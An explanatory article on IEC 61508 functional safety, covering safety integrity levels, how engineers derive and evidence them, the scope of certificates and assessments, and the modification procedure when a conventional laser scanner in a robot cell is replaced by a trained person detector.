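# Safety integrity levels and the re-certification of safety functions that contain AI

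## What is a safety function, and what does a certificate cover?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective equipment that has to act, such as a sensor that stops a machine or a valve that shuts when pressure climbs. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the field's main standard, IEC 61508. Its overview of the subject defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs (IEC, 2022). A fire wall also protects people, but without having to switch or move. *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, classifies it as passive protection, which the term does not cover (Lundteigen, 2026).

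Companies that sell or run such equipment usually have to show evidence that the protection works, and that evidence concerns one particular design. Engineers later change the design by replacing old sensors or correcting software, and some now want to replace a conventional component with one trained on data. How much of an approval remains valid after such a change depends on what the approval covered.

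### Hazard, risk and safety function

A hazard is a potential source of harm. In Lundteigen's example of a washing machine, the turning drum is a hazard, and the hazardous event is someone opening the door while it turns. Risk combines how often such an event happens with how bad the outcome is. No machine has zero risk, so an authority, a company or society has to decide what risk is tolerable, and engineers then work out how far the machine's risk exceeds that level. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide, gives removing or reducing the hazard through the design itself priority over adding protective systems.

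In an invented robot cell, an industrial robot loads heavy castings into a machine tool. A fence closes three sides of the cell, and the fourth stays open so that workers can bring in parts. The hazard is the moving arm, and the hazardous event is a person walking within its reach. At the open side, a laser scanner sweeps an invisible beam just above the floor and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. If anything comes inside a boundary the engineers have set, the scanner switches off its output signal. A safety controller detects the loss of signal and opens two contactors (heavy-duty switches), which cut the power to the robot's motors.

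The robot cell's safety function is to stop the robot when a person enters. A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a given hazard arises. Here the safe state is a robot without power. The specification of a safety function states what it must do, which comes from the hazard analysis, and how reliably it must do it, which comes from the risk assessment. As an example of what a function must do, IEC describes a pressure vessel where a named valve should open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. For reliability, IEC 61508 uses four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. The robot cell's stop function has to meet SIL 2.

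Nearly every safety function consists of a sensor, some logic, and a final element that acts on the physical world. In the cell, these are the scanner, the controller and the contactors. The SIL applies to the whole chain. When engineers call a scanner a "SIL 2 scanner", they mean it is good enough for use in safety functions up to SIL 2. If it is wired to a poor controller, the function will still not reach SIL 2.

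### Random and systematic failures

Parts of this chain can wear out. The scanner's laser diode fades, or a contactor welds shut after years of switching. These are random hardware failures. Nobody can predict when a particular contactor will fail, but a large population of them fails at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can use in their calculations.

Systematic failures come from a mistake. Suppose the engineer who set the scanner's boundary assumed too slow a walking speed. Anyone who walks in briskly will reach the arm before it stops, every time, and replacing the scanner with a new one that has the same settings won't help. According to the definition in the technical report ISO/TR 12489, reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a systematic failure, unlike a random one, occurs with probability 1 once the triggering conditions are present. The mistake can lie in the specification,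 the design, the data or the maintenance instructions, and the remedy is to change whichever contains it.

Software cannot wear out, so all its failures are systematic. The processor and memory it runs on can fail at random, but that is a hardware failure even when it corrupts the program. Given the same inputs and internal state, the program itself does the same thing in its tenth year as on its first day. IEC (1997), a draft of the first edition's definitions, notes that "Software is not capable of being maintained; rather, it is modified." Every repair to software is therefore a design change. The draft also states that engineers can quantify random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy but usually cannot quantify systematic ones, because the events that lead to them are hard to foresee.

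This difficulty shaped the standard. Lundteigen recounts that before the 1980s, safety logic ran on electromechanical relays, which engineers understood well. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety professionals doubted that they belonged in protective systems, because software was harder to inspect, its faults could stay hidden until a rare operating condition triggered them, and people could alter it too easily. The industry used IEC 61508, first published in 1998, to allow such technology under certain conditions. According to IEC, the standard introduced safety integrity levels because systematic failures are important.

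Some accident data supports the concern. Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery, and sorted them by the stage at which the primary cause arose. According to the IEC, 44% arose in specification, 15% in design and implementation, 6% in installation and commissioning, 15% in operation and maintenance, and 20% in changes after commissioning. That last share is about seven incidents, too few for a precise figure, and the study gives no rate of failure per change. The results are still a reason not to treat a change to a safety system as minor.

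### The family of standards and the safety lifecycle

IEC 61508 is a generic standard. Its first three parts contain the general requirements, the hardware requirements and the software requirements; Part 4 holds the definitions, and the rest is guidance. Manufacturers of sensors and controllers use it directly when they want to sell one product into several industries. Committees in particular industries have built their own standards on it:

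- IEC 61511 covers process plants such as refineries, and its main users are plant owners and the engineering firms that work for them.
- IEC 62061 covers machinery.
- ISO 13849-1 also covers machinery but does not descend from IEC 61508. It was already in wide use when IEC 62061 appeared, and it has its own grades, the performance levels PL a to PL e. A machine builder may choose either standard.

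The robot cell is a machine, so its builder would work to IEC 62061 or ISO 13849-1. The scanner's manufacturer would probably also have worked to IEC 61508, whose current edition dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the record for IEC (2026). *Standards Development*, by the British industry group The 61508 Association, gives an expected publication date of early 2027.

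All these standards cover a system's whole life. The safety lifecycle in IEC 61508 has sixteen phases. The first phases cover the equipment's concept and scope, the hazard and risk analysis, and the resulting safety requirements, which engineers then allocate to particular protective systems. Next they write the detailed specification and build the system, while others plan its installation, validation and maintenance. After installation, engineers validate the system by checking on site that it does what the hazard analysis called for. The last phases are operation and maintenance, modification and retrofit, and decommissioning.

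The standard's diagram has an arrow from the modification phase back to whichever earlier phase the change affects. Lundteigen puts the operating period at ten to thirty years and sometimes more, so most systems will be modified and return to an earlier phase at some point, if only because suppliers stop making the original parts.

### Assessment, certificate and legal conformity

When people in industry call equipment "approved" or "certified", they may be referring to a functional safety assessment, a certificate for a component, or the legal conformity of a complete machine.

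Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1 requires a functional safety assessment, which is an independent judgement on whether a project has achieved the functional safety it needs. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), written by a consultant at the certification body, explains that the standard calls for several assessments during the lifecycle, not the single final audit that many people assume. The assessors read the main documents, sample others and interview the people involved. Lundteigen estimates that this takes one or two people a few days of preparation and a visit of a day or two. An assessment of that size can test the project's evidence but cannot replace it.

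The assessor has to be more independent as the SIL rises. At the lower levels, separating roles inside the company may be enough. At the higher levels, the assessor should belong to a separate organisation, though this need not be an outside firm. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* (2025) reproduces IEC's answer that a company may use an internal unit with the necessary skills, provided that the unit's management and resources are separate from those of the development team. A system can therefore satisfy IEC 61508 without third-party certification.

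Certifying components is a market practice that IEC 61508 does not require. A manufacturer develops a sensor or controller to the standard, which makes it a "compliant item", and then usually pays an independent body, such as one of the German TÜV companies, to examine it. The standard does require a safety manual, which tells the buyer how to use the part safely, and The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) concludes that a product with a certificate but no manual does not comply. Intertek's *What IEC 61508 Certificates Really Mean* (2026) also calls certification optional, which carries some weight because Intertek sells certification.

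IEC does not certify anything itself. The foreword to a draft of the new definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), leaves certification to independent bodies. Those bodies have no common worldwide scheme, and they interpret the standard differently. Anyone may issue a document with the word "certificate" on it, though a national accreditation body checks the work of certifiers that seek accreditation. Buyers still want certificates because most of the industry standards assume that the parts in a system have either a certificate or a documented record of use, and because buyers can seldom see a supplier's confidential design files.

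A certificate has a narrow scope. CSA Group's *Functional Safety Certificate* for Rotork's IQ3 valve actuator is a typical case. It confirms that the actuator meets Part 2 of the standard, which covers hardware, as an element for safety functions up to SIL 2 when used without a backup unit. It does not cover any particular plant, because the certifier has not seen the plant. The 61508 Association advises that every certificate should identify the hardware and software versions, the safety functions examined, the highest SIL the part can support, and the limits of use. It warns that the same product may not achieve any SIL in a different configuration or with different software.

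The Association also describes a manufacturer that asks a certifier to leave the software part of the standard out of scope, even though its level sensor relies on software to perform its safety function. In the Association's view, nobody should issue such a certificate, and it would be worthless because nobody has established that the sensor as a whole complies. The example is relevant to anyone offered a certified camera with uncertified recognition software.

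Legal conformity concerns the machine as a whole. In the European Union, a manufacturer must show that a machine meets the essential requirements of machinery law before selling it, and the CE mark shows that the manufacturer has declared this. Technical standards are linked to these requirements only indirectly. According to the foreword by CENELEC (2021), the European electrotechnical standards body, the EU authorities commissioned the European version of IEC 62061, which supports the essential requirements. IEC 61508, by contrast, is not harmonised under any EU directive, so a manufacturer cannot gain a legal presumption of conformity by citing it alone (Gofore, *Understanding IEC 61508*, 2025).

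Re-certification means a new or amended approval by an independent body after a change. IEC 61508 has a phase for modification and a clause on assessment, but it never requires a certificate, so it doesn't require re-certification either. That duty comes from elsewhere, such as conditions the certifier attached to the original certificate. A company that re-examines its own change has carried out a re-assessment, which may be all the standard requires.

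### A trained detector in the robot cell

The scanner in the robot cell cannot distinguish a person from a pallet. It stops the robot for both, so the owner loses production every time a cart rolls over the boundary. The owner wants to replace the scanner with a camera and a model trained to detect people, which would stop the robot only for them.

The detector is a learned component, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Its developers run it on many images in which people have marked the human figures, and an algorithm adjusts the detector's parameters until its outputs match the marks closely enough.

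The safety function as specified has not changed, since the robot must still stop when a person enters, and the controller and contactors stay in place. But the cell now recognises people in a completely different way. The scanner only had to register that something was there, whereas the detector must also classify it correctly. If it mistakes a crouching worker in a dark coat for a pallet, the robot keeps moving. That would be a systematic failure. If the owner freezes the model, so that its parameters no longer change in use, the detector will make the same error whenever it receives the same image.

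The scanner's certificate is still valid for that model, but it does not cover the camera and detector that replaced the scanner, which need their own evidence. The earlier assessment of the stop function and the legal conformity of the cell both relied on the scanner, and each has its own rules for what must happen after its removal.

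## How does the severity of a failure decide how much evidence is needed?

The robot cell's stop function has to meet SIL 2 because of its risk assessment, in which engineers considered how much harm the arm could do, how often people walk in, and whether they could get clear in time. The SIL determines much of what the builder has to prove, including how many parts need a backup and who may check the work.

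### What the levels mean in numbers

IEC 61508 attaches a range of failure figures to each level. It uses two measures, because some protective equipment acts far more often than the rest. A shutdown valve in a chemical plant may wait years for its first real call. For functions that face less than one demand a year on average, engineers calculate the average probability that the function fails when called on (PFD). Workers walk up to the robot cell many times a shift, so a scanner that has failed dangerously will soon meet a demand. What matters there is how often such failures arise, and the measure is the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH). Lundteigen gives the ranges:

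| Level | PFD (less than one demand a year) | PFH (more frequent or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A function with a PFD of 0.005 fails on average once in 200 calls, which puts it in SIL 2. The inverse of the PFD, here 200, is the risk reduction factor. If the pressure in a tank climbs dangerously once a year and this function is the only protection, the tank will burst about once in 200 years.

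For the robot cell, SIL 2 allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about one in 114 years of continuous operation. Performance level PL d in ISO 13849-1 covers the same PFH range, so a builder who chose that standard would face a similar target.

The scale has limits at both ends. In the introduction to the 2010 edition, IEC bars claims of a PFD below 0.00001 or a PFH below 10⁻⁹ for a single electronic system, because these values are about the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) calculates that, with one demand a year, SIL 4 already means no more than one failure in 10,000 years. Lundteigen reports that some industries exclude SIL 4 as unrealistic to build and operate, while railway signalling relies on it because few other systems there can provide the risk reduction. At the low end, the standard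 does not cover a function that may fail more than once in ten demands.

### How engineers arrive at a level

IEC 61508 leaves open both the SIL of any particular function and the method for determining it. Part 5 gives example methods. The simplest is the risk graph, a decision tree that a team works through in a meeting.

The team first classifies the consequence as minor injury, serious permanent injury or a single death, several deaths, or very many deaths. It then decides whether people are in the danger zone rarely or for much of the time, and whether someone who noticed the danger could escape. These answers determine the row of the graph. The demand rate, meaning how often the hazardous event would happen without the safety function, determines which of three columns applies. The team reads off the SIL where the row and column meet. No special safety function is necessary at the lowest-risk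 corner of the graph, and a single system is not enough at the highest-risk corner.

In the robot cell, an arm swinging a casting could kill one person. Workers bring in parts all day, and the arm moves too fast for them to step back. The team puts the demand rate in the middle column, and the graph gives SIL 2. If workers entered only once a week, the graph would give SIL 1, even though the severity would be the same.

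A risk graph is quick to use, but words such as "rarely" have no fixed meaning until a company decides what frequency they stand for. Two companies that choose different frequencies can reach different safety integrity levels for the same machine.

Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) puts numbers in place of the words. The US Center for Chemical Process Safety developed it, and the process industries use it widely. According to Lundteigen, a workshop of plant specialists fills in a table for each hazardous event as follows:

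1. They list everything that could start the event and estimate how often each cause occurs.
2. They multiply each frequency by the failure probability of every existing protection that would act against that cause. The ordinary control system may count for a factor of 0.1 at best, since a better figure would treat it as a safety function.
3. They multiply again by any condition that makes harm less likely, such as a rescue team that could keep a fire from spreading.
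4. They add up the results for all causes and compare the total with the frequency the company tolerates. Any gap becomes the target for a new or better safety function.

In Lundteigen's example, a tank could explode from overpressure about once in 833 years, and the company tolerates once in 10,000 years. A new function with a PFD of 0.05 reduces the frequency to about once in 16,667 years. That function needs only SIL 1, even though it guards against an explosion, because the other protections already provide most of the risk reduction.

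### A tank that changes level

An invented plant has a tank of flammable liquid under pressure. About once in ten years, a control fault closes the outlet and the pressure climbs. A mechanical relief valve should then open, but it fails once in 100 times. That leaves 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 ruptures a year, or one in a thousand years. A rupture would kill one worker, and the company tolerates two such events in a million years, or 0.000002 a year. The plant therefore needs a shutdown function with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of at most 0.000002 ÷ 0.001 = 0.002, which is SIL 2.

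The company then builds a workshop beside the tank. A rupture would now kill ten people, so the company cuts the tolerable frequency tenfold. The required PFD falls to 0.0002, and the function needs SIL 3. Later, engineers replace the unreliable control equipment, and dangerous pressure rises become ten times rarer. The required PFD returns to 0.002 and the level to SIL 2, although a rupture would still kill ten people.

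| Case | Demands a year | Ruptures a year with relief valve alone | Tolerable ruptures a year | Required PFD | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One death | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.002 | SIL 2 |
| Ten deaths | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0000002 | 0.0002 | SIL 3 |
| Ten deaths, fewer demands | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0000002 | 0.002 | SIL 2 |

The SIL therefore depends on how much risk reduction the function must provide, and the severity of the consequence is only one factor in that. Engineers can choose how to divide the reduction between protections. Lundteigen describes a tank whose risk must be cut by a factor of 2,000. A single SIL 3 safety function can achieve this, or a SIL 2 function can work alongside a different kind of protection that fails at most one time in 20.

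Such sharing works only if the protections are independent. If the relief valve and the pressure sensor of the invented tank sit on the same pipe, one blockage can disable both, and multiplying their failure probabilities gives a figure that is far too low. An error in the estimated fault rate can also change the required SIL. If the control fault in the first case occurs once in four years instead of once in ten, the required PFD is 0.0008, and the function that the company built to SIL 2 should have met SIL 3.

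The tolerable frequency is also a choice rather than an engineering result. The tenfold cut for ten deaths was one option, and a company that especially fears large accidents might cut further. Lundteigen points out that any such threshold implies accepting some deaths, however rare. The offshore oil industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years, and usually sets a limit ten times stricter for each event that could cause the loss. British practice adds a duty to keep reducing a tolerable risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so meeting the calculated SIL may not be enough where that duty applies.

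### What a higher level adds to the evidence

*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* argues that if engineers use a SIL to define how safe a function must be, they should judge any claim of achieved safety against the same SIL. IEC 61508 applies this to the hardware, the development process, and the assessment.

For hardware, the level sets a minimum fault tolerance. Fault tolerance is the number of dangerous faults a group of parts can have and still do its job. The robot cell has two contactors, and either can cut the power alone. If one welds shut, the other still stops the robot, so the pair tolerates one fault.

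How much tolerance a part needs also depends on how it tends to fail. Engineers calculate its safe failure fraction, the share of failures that either leave the equipment safe or trigger the part's own diagnostics in time. They also classify it as type A, for simple devices with well-known failure modes and enough failure data, or type B for everything else. Controllers and sensors with processors are usually type B. Lundteigen reproduces the standard's limits for that type:

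| Safe failure fraction | No fault tolerated | One fault tolerated | Two faults tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| Above 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Lundteigen applies these limits to a pressure shutdown at SIL 2. The sensors are type B with a safe failure fraction of 85%, the controller is type B with 95%, and the valve is type A with 62%. The function needs one controller, one valve and two sensors, either of which can trigger it. At SIL 3, it would need at least three sensors, two controllers and two valves of the same kinds. If the invented tank used these parts, the new workshop next door would make the additional parts necessary.

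The engineers must also show by calculation that the whole chain, from sensor to valve, meets the target PFD. For a single part, the usual approximation is PFD = λτ/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that diagnostics miss and τ is the time between tests. A valve that fails this way once in 250 years and is tested every year has a PFD of 0.004 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.002. In the first tank case, that is the entire allowance, with nothing left for the sensor and controller. Testing twice a year would halve the valve's PFD to 0.001.

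A safety function has to meet a separate rule on fault tolerance as well as the target for its calculated PFD. Lundteigen explains the rule as a limit on how much engineers can rely on the calculation. An engineer who uses optimistic failure rates will get a PFD that is too low and may leave out a backup that the function needs.

A backup does not help if both copies contain the same design mistake. IEC 61508 addresses such systematic failures through the way people specify, design and check the system, and its tables grade dozens of techniques by safety integrity level (SIL). A project may replace a "recommended" technique with a comparable one without giving reasons, but it must explain why if it omits a "highly recommended" one. Some hardware measures are mandatory. A few techniques are "not recommended", including artificial intelligence for fault correction from SIL 2 upward, and a project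 that uses one must justify it.

Part 3 grades software techniques by the systematic capability the software needs, according to the abstract by IEC (2010). Systematic capability is the highest SIL for which an element's development gives confidence that its makers avoided systematic failures. A programming language that strictly checks data types is highly recommended at every level. Automated analysis for error-prone uses of the language has no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2 but is highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4. Formal methods, which use mathematics to specify software and prove its properties, are recommended at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommended at SIL 4.

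A higher level can also require the same technique to be applied more thoroughly. For example, every project has to document each step of hardware development, but the required effectiveness of that documentation is low at SIL 1 and SIL 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4.

Manufacturers build some of these rules into their tools. Lundteigen cites a safety controller made by ABB. Engineers may program it with function block diagrams up to SIL 3, but they may use sequential function charts, a notation for step-by-step procedures, only up to SIL 2. For some violations, the programming software shows a warning that the engineer has to acknowledge. For others, it refuses to load the program into the controller.

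A product assessment examines both kinds of evidence. *The CASS Guide* (CASS Scheme Association, 2023), which describes a free British assessment method, divides the work into an analysis of random failures and fault tolerance, and a review of the development methods that determine systematic capability. According to the guide, when a certificate describes a product as "SIL 2 capable", the number usually reflects whichever property sets the lowest limit, and it depends on assumptions about how the product's failures would affect the safety function. The association advises designers to treat the figure as provisional and check every property in the safety manual against their own application. In the robot cell, a camera's hardware might be reliable enough for SIL 2 while its software supports only SIL 1.

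### Who may judge the evidence

According to the 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), validation compares the finished system with its specification, while an assessor also judges whether the specification is complete and sufficient. The assessor must be satisfied that the project has controlled both random and systematic failures, and then recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

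People who have spent months on a design tend to find it convincing. Intertek describes the rules on independence as a protection against this bias as much as against technical error. The rules distinguish between an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation. Intertek reports that many companies discover late in a project that an arrangement acceptable at SIL 2 is not enough at SIL 3.

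Two tables in Part 1 set the minimum. The draft of that part by IEC (1997) uses the SIL for the phase in which engineers design and build the system. For the phases before and after, it uses the consequence of a failure, and this group includes modification. The requirements run in parallel:

| Design and build | Other lifecycle phases | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Minor injury | Person |
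| SIL 2 | Serious permanent injury, or one death | Person or department, depending on the project |
| SIL 3 | Several deaths | Department or organisation, depending on the project |
| SIL 4 | Very many deaths | Organisation |

The contents list of the published first edition (IEC, 1998) shows the same division of phases, and Intertek refers to both tables in the 2010 edition. The draft only "highly recommended" these levels and let a project depart from them if it recorded its reasons. *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page by the Japanese automation company Yokogawa, reproduces the 2010 table for design, which lists the levels as the minimum required.

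Severity does set the burden of evidence directly in one respect. When demands on the hypothetical tank became rarer, its shutdown function dropped from SIL 3 to SIL 2, so an independent person may again be enough to assess the design. But a rupture would still kill several people, so assessing the hazard analysis or the tank's operation still requires at least an independent department, however rarely the pressure rises.

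Where the table leaves a choice, the 1997 draft favours the more independent assessor when there is a lack of experience with similar designs, greater complexity, a novel design, novel technology, or few standardised features. Replacing a laser scanner with a trained model that detects people would meet most of these conditions. The robot cell's stop function remains at SIL 2, but an independent department would probably have to assess the new design, whereas an independent person could have assessed the old one.

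The builder of the cell might not face this requirement. In 2019 The 61508 Association noted that the two machinery standards, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, did not explicitly require a functional safety assessment. It added that managers would still need some equivalent review, because a regulator will want evidence that someone is managing the risks.

These tables are also about to change. IEC's draft third edition moves the rules on independence into a binding annex, with separate tables for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment.

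### The dispute over SIL for software

The numbers in the SIL table come from the study of parts that wear out, but the standard also applies them to safety functions that contain software. The introduction to the 2010 edition states that systematic failures generally cannot be quantified, but it allows a project to claim that a safety function achieves its target figure if the project has met all the standard's requirements. The draft third edition keeps this provision.

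*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes similar statements from two standards in other fields. According to MIL-STD-882E, a US military safety standard, the failure probability of a single software function is difficult at best to determine and cannot be derived from historical data. DO-178C, which covers aircraft software, states that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures".

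Critics object that the standard accepts good process in place of measurement. A team can follow every highly recommended technique for SIL 3 and still not know how often its program will fail. The target failure rate falls by a factor of ten from one level to the next, but the standard cites no data showing that software written to the SIL 3 list fails a tenth as often as software written to the SIL 2 list. According to the standard, its requirements are based on industry experience and judgement.

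*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) shows how assuming an implausibly low failure rate for software can mislead engineers. In its example, a system fails if part C fails, or if a software component A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B has a failure rate of 1 in 100 and C of 1 in 100,000. Analysts often give A such a low rate that C looks like the weakest point and gets all the attention. If they can justify only 1 in 100 for A, then A and B fail together once in 10,000 times, ten times as often as C, so the money should have gone into A and B.

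Defenders of the standard reply that its techniques are meant to prevent mistakes and find those that still occur, so that systematic failures become negligible compared with the target. The techniques were never meant to produce a failure rate. Lundteigen likewise presents the SIL as a means of matching effort to risk in matters that PFD and PFH do not fully capture. The same 2014 paper accepts that the large amount of safety-critical software in use today demonstrates the value of process-based methods. Engineers also often have no way to measure a program's failure rate, and they must still decide how carefully to write and test the code.

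The reply justifies asking for process evidence, and for more of it at higher levels, but it does not make the resulting SIL a measurement of the software. The CASS Scheme Association's (2023) guide to software assessment includes a notice that Britain's Health and Safety Executive does not commit its inspectors to accepting such an assessment as sufficient evidence that software is safe.

How much this matters depends on how much of the function's risk lies in its software. For the invented tank, a PFD of 0.002 covers sensors that drift and valves that stick, and a short shutdown program that engineers can read line by line adds little uncertainty. More of the person detector's risk lies in its software. Its supplier can calculate a PFH for the camera's electronics, processor and memory, and the figure may fall well within SIL 2, but the calculation would not include failures to recognise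 a crouching worker, however often they happened.

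## What do functional-safety standards require when a part is changed?

IEC 61508 treats a change to an approved safety system as a phase of the system's life, with its own procedure. Clause 7.16 of Part 1 covers changes to the protection as a whole, clause 7.8 of Part 2 covers changes to the electronic system, and clause 7.8 of Part 3 covers changes to its software. The standards for process plants and machinery have their own modification clauses.

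### The change procedure

The 1997 draft of Part 1 by IEC contains the procedure in seven short requirements and a flow chart. Stålhane, Katta and Myklebust, in *Change Impact Analysis in Agile Development*, quote three of those requirements from the standard itself, in almost the same words. A company has to plan the procedure before it changes anything, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Someone submits a request that names the hazards the change may affect, describes the change to hardware and software, and gives the reason. Nothing further happens until a person with the necessary authority approves it.
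2. Engineers carry out an impact analysis. It has to include enough hazard and risk analysis to show which lifecycle phases they must repeat, and how thoroughly.
3. Whoever is responsible decides, on the results of that analysis, whether the work may go ahead.
4. If the change affects functional safety, the project goes back to the appropriate lifecycle phase and then carries out all the later phases under the standard's normal rules.
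5. Along the way, engineers repeat the validation of the system and the verification, which checks the output of each phase against its input.
6. The company keeps a dated record of the request, the impact analysis, the new test results and every document the change affects.

Almost anything can prompt a change, such as a recurring fault, a new law, a different use of the machine, or a request from production. The owner of the robot cell, who wants fewer stops for passing carts, would be making a production request. A change meant to improve safety has to go through the same steps.

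In step 2, the engineers also have to consider the period of the work itself and any other changes under way. If the cell's scanner comes off on Monday and the camera starts working on Wednesday, nothing stops the robot at the open side for two days, so the owner has to switch the robot off or find another safeguard. The analysis may also show that the function needs a different SIL. For the pressure tank with the new workshop beside it, the requirement rose from SIL 2 to SIL 3 although nobody had changed the shutdown system.

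The cost of a change depends mostly on step 4. The hazard and risk analysis is the third of the sixteen lifecycle phases, so a strict reading of the requirement to carry out all later phases would make returning to it almost as expensive as developing a new system. But the impact analysis also determines how broad and detailed the repeated work must be. Engineers who reopen the hazard analysis because of a camera don't have to re-examine how the gripper might drop a casting if they can show that the camera doesn't affect that hazard.

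Assessment can also build on earlier work. Under the draft, assessors are to consider the work done since the previous assessment and how far the project has followed earlier recommendations. The draft's one firm deadline is that an assessment must take place before the hazards are present, which for the robot cell means before the robot runs with people nearby.

The draft also warns engineers not to reuse the original test procedures without checking that they are still valid and practicable. In the robot cell, for example, a technician can test the laser scanner by holding a rod inside its boundary and confirming that the robot stops. A camera that detects only people should ignore the rod, so it would fail this test even when working correctly. If the technician then dropped the test without replacing it, the camera would have no routine check.

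Part 2 of IEC (1999) has a separate clause on modifying the electronic system. It requires at least the same level of expertise, tools, planning and management as the original development, followed by re-verification and revalidation. A maintenance team that can fit and adjust a scanner would therefore need help from someone who understands how developers train and test a detector.

### Finding out what a change affects

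Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines impact analysis as determining how a change to one function or component affects the others, both in the same system and elsewhere. As Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues point out in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, it does not define "modification". The standard therefore states no size below which a change is exempt from the procedure, and the impact analysis has to show that even a small change is harmless.

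IEC 61508 does not explain how to do an impact analysis or how to document one. IEC publishes separate standards for fault trees, design reviews and several other methods, but Myklebust and colleagues found none for impact analysis. Stålhane and colleagues see an advantage in this lack of guidance, because a developer and an assessor can agree on what a particular case needs, but they say it also leaves companies new to the field "totally in the dark".

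After a change, the report on the analysis of that change is one of the main documents that an assessor or certifier receives. Myklebust and colleagues, who offer a template for such reports, know of several inadequate ones that delayed a product by months or years or prevented its approval. They don't say how often this happens.

The method described by Myklebust and colleagues starts from traceability, the recorded links between each safety requirement and the code, tests and documents that depend on it. The team follows the links from the part that will change and lists everything else that has to change with it. It then assesses the risks, including the risk of leaving the system as it is, and chooses the tests. Myklebust and colleagues say the analysis becomes extremely difficult and costly without the links.

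Stålhane, Hanssen and colleagues, in *Agile Change Impact Analysis of Safety Critical Software*, cite research on a jet engine controller at Rolls-Royce, where system engineers tended to rely on experience rather than a systematic method to assess changes. They also cite Lindvall and Sandahl's observation that many software engineers do not predict the complete impact of a change. An independent check is one remedy, and ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* recommends that a competent person or team write the assessment and that another competent, independent person review and approve it.

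Another problem is that companies usually finish the impact analysis and get it accepted before they begin development, and may then discover effects that the analysis missed. Stålhane, Hanssen and colleagues propose a shorter analysis at the start and a second part that continues throughout development. They had not yet tried this in industry, but it would suit a learned component, because nobody can say which people a person detector will miss until the supplier has trained and tested it. An impact analysis completed before then would have to leave out the most important effect of the change.

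*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) defines the task mathematically. An assurance case (called a safety case when it concerns safety) is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Suppose an object x, such as a program, has a property P, and someone changes x into x′. A regression analysis is a function R_P(x, x′) that returns, roughly, ✓ if the property carries over, X if it does not, and ? if someone has to check. The method assigns one of these values to every goal, reasoning step and item of evidence in the case, working up from the supporting items to the goals.

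The method makes it easier to see which parts of an argument depend on a changed item, but someone still has to use judgement to supply an analysis that determines whether each part gets a ✓ or a ?. A tool may be able to prove that two versions of a short program behave identically, but it can't do this for a laser scanner and a trained detector, because they don't behave identically.

### What each level asks for when software changes

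Clause 7.8 of Part 3 applies the procedure to software. It is meant to let engineers correct, extend or adapt validated software while keeping its safety integrity level. In the IEC (1997) version, the impact analysis must determine whether a hazard and risk analysis is needed and which phases of the software lifecycle the project must repeat. The plan for the change then names the staff and the competence they need, specifies the change in detail, and sets out how much testing and revalidation the safety integrity level requires.

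Table A.8 of that draft grades six measures:

| Measure | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Re-verify changed software modules | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Re-verify affected software modules | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
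| Revalidate the complete system | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Software configuration management | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Data recording and analysis | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

Configuration management means tracking which version of each item belongs to which version of the system. The assessor has to agree to a project's reasons for leaving out a highly recommended measure. The 2010 edition adds regression validation as an alternative to revalidating the complete system. In regression validation, engineers rerun a selection of earlier tests to check that the change has not broken something that used to work.

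Suppose the shutdown program of the pressure tank has separate modules for reading the sensors, comparing their values, timing the response and closing the valve. An engineer changes a single number in the timing module to shorten a delay, and the valve module uses the timing module's output. At every SIL, the engineer should analyse the impact of the change and verify the timing module again. The draft recommends verifying the valve module again at SIL 1 and highly recommends it from SIL 2 up. At SIL 3, it also highly recommends validating the complete system again.

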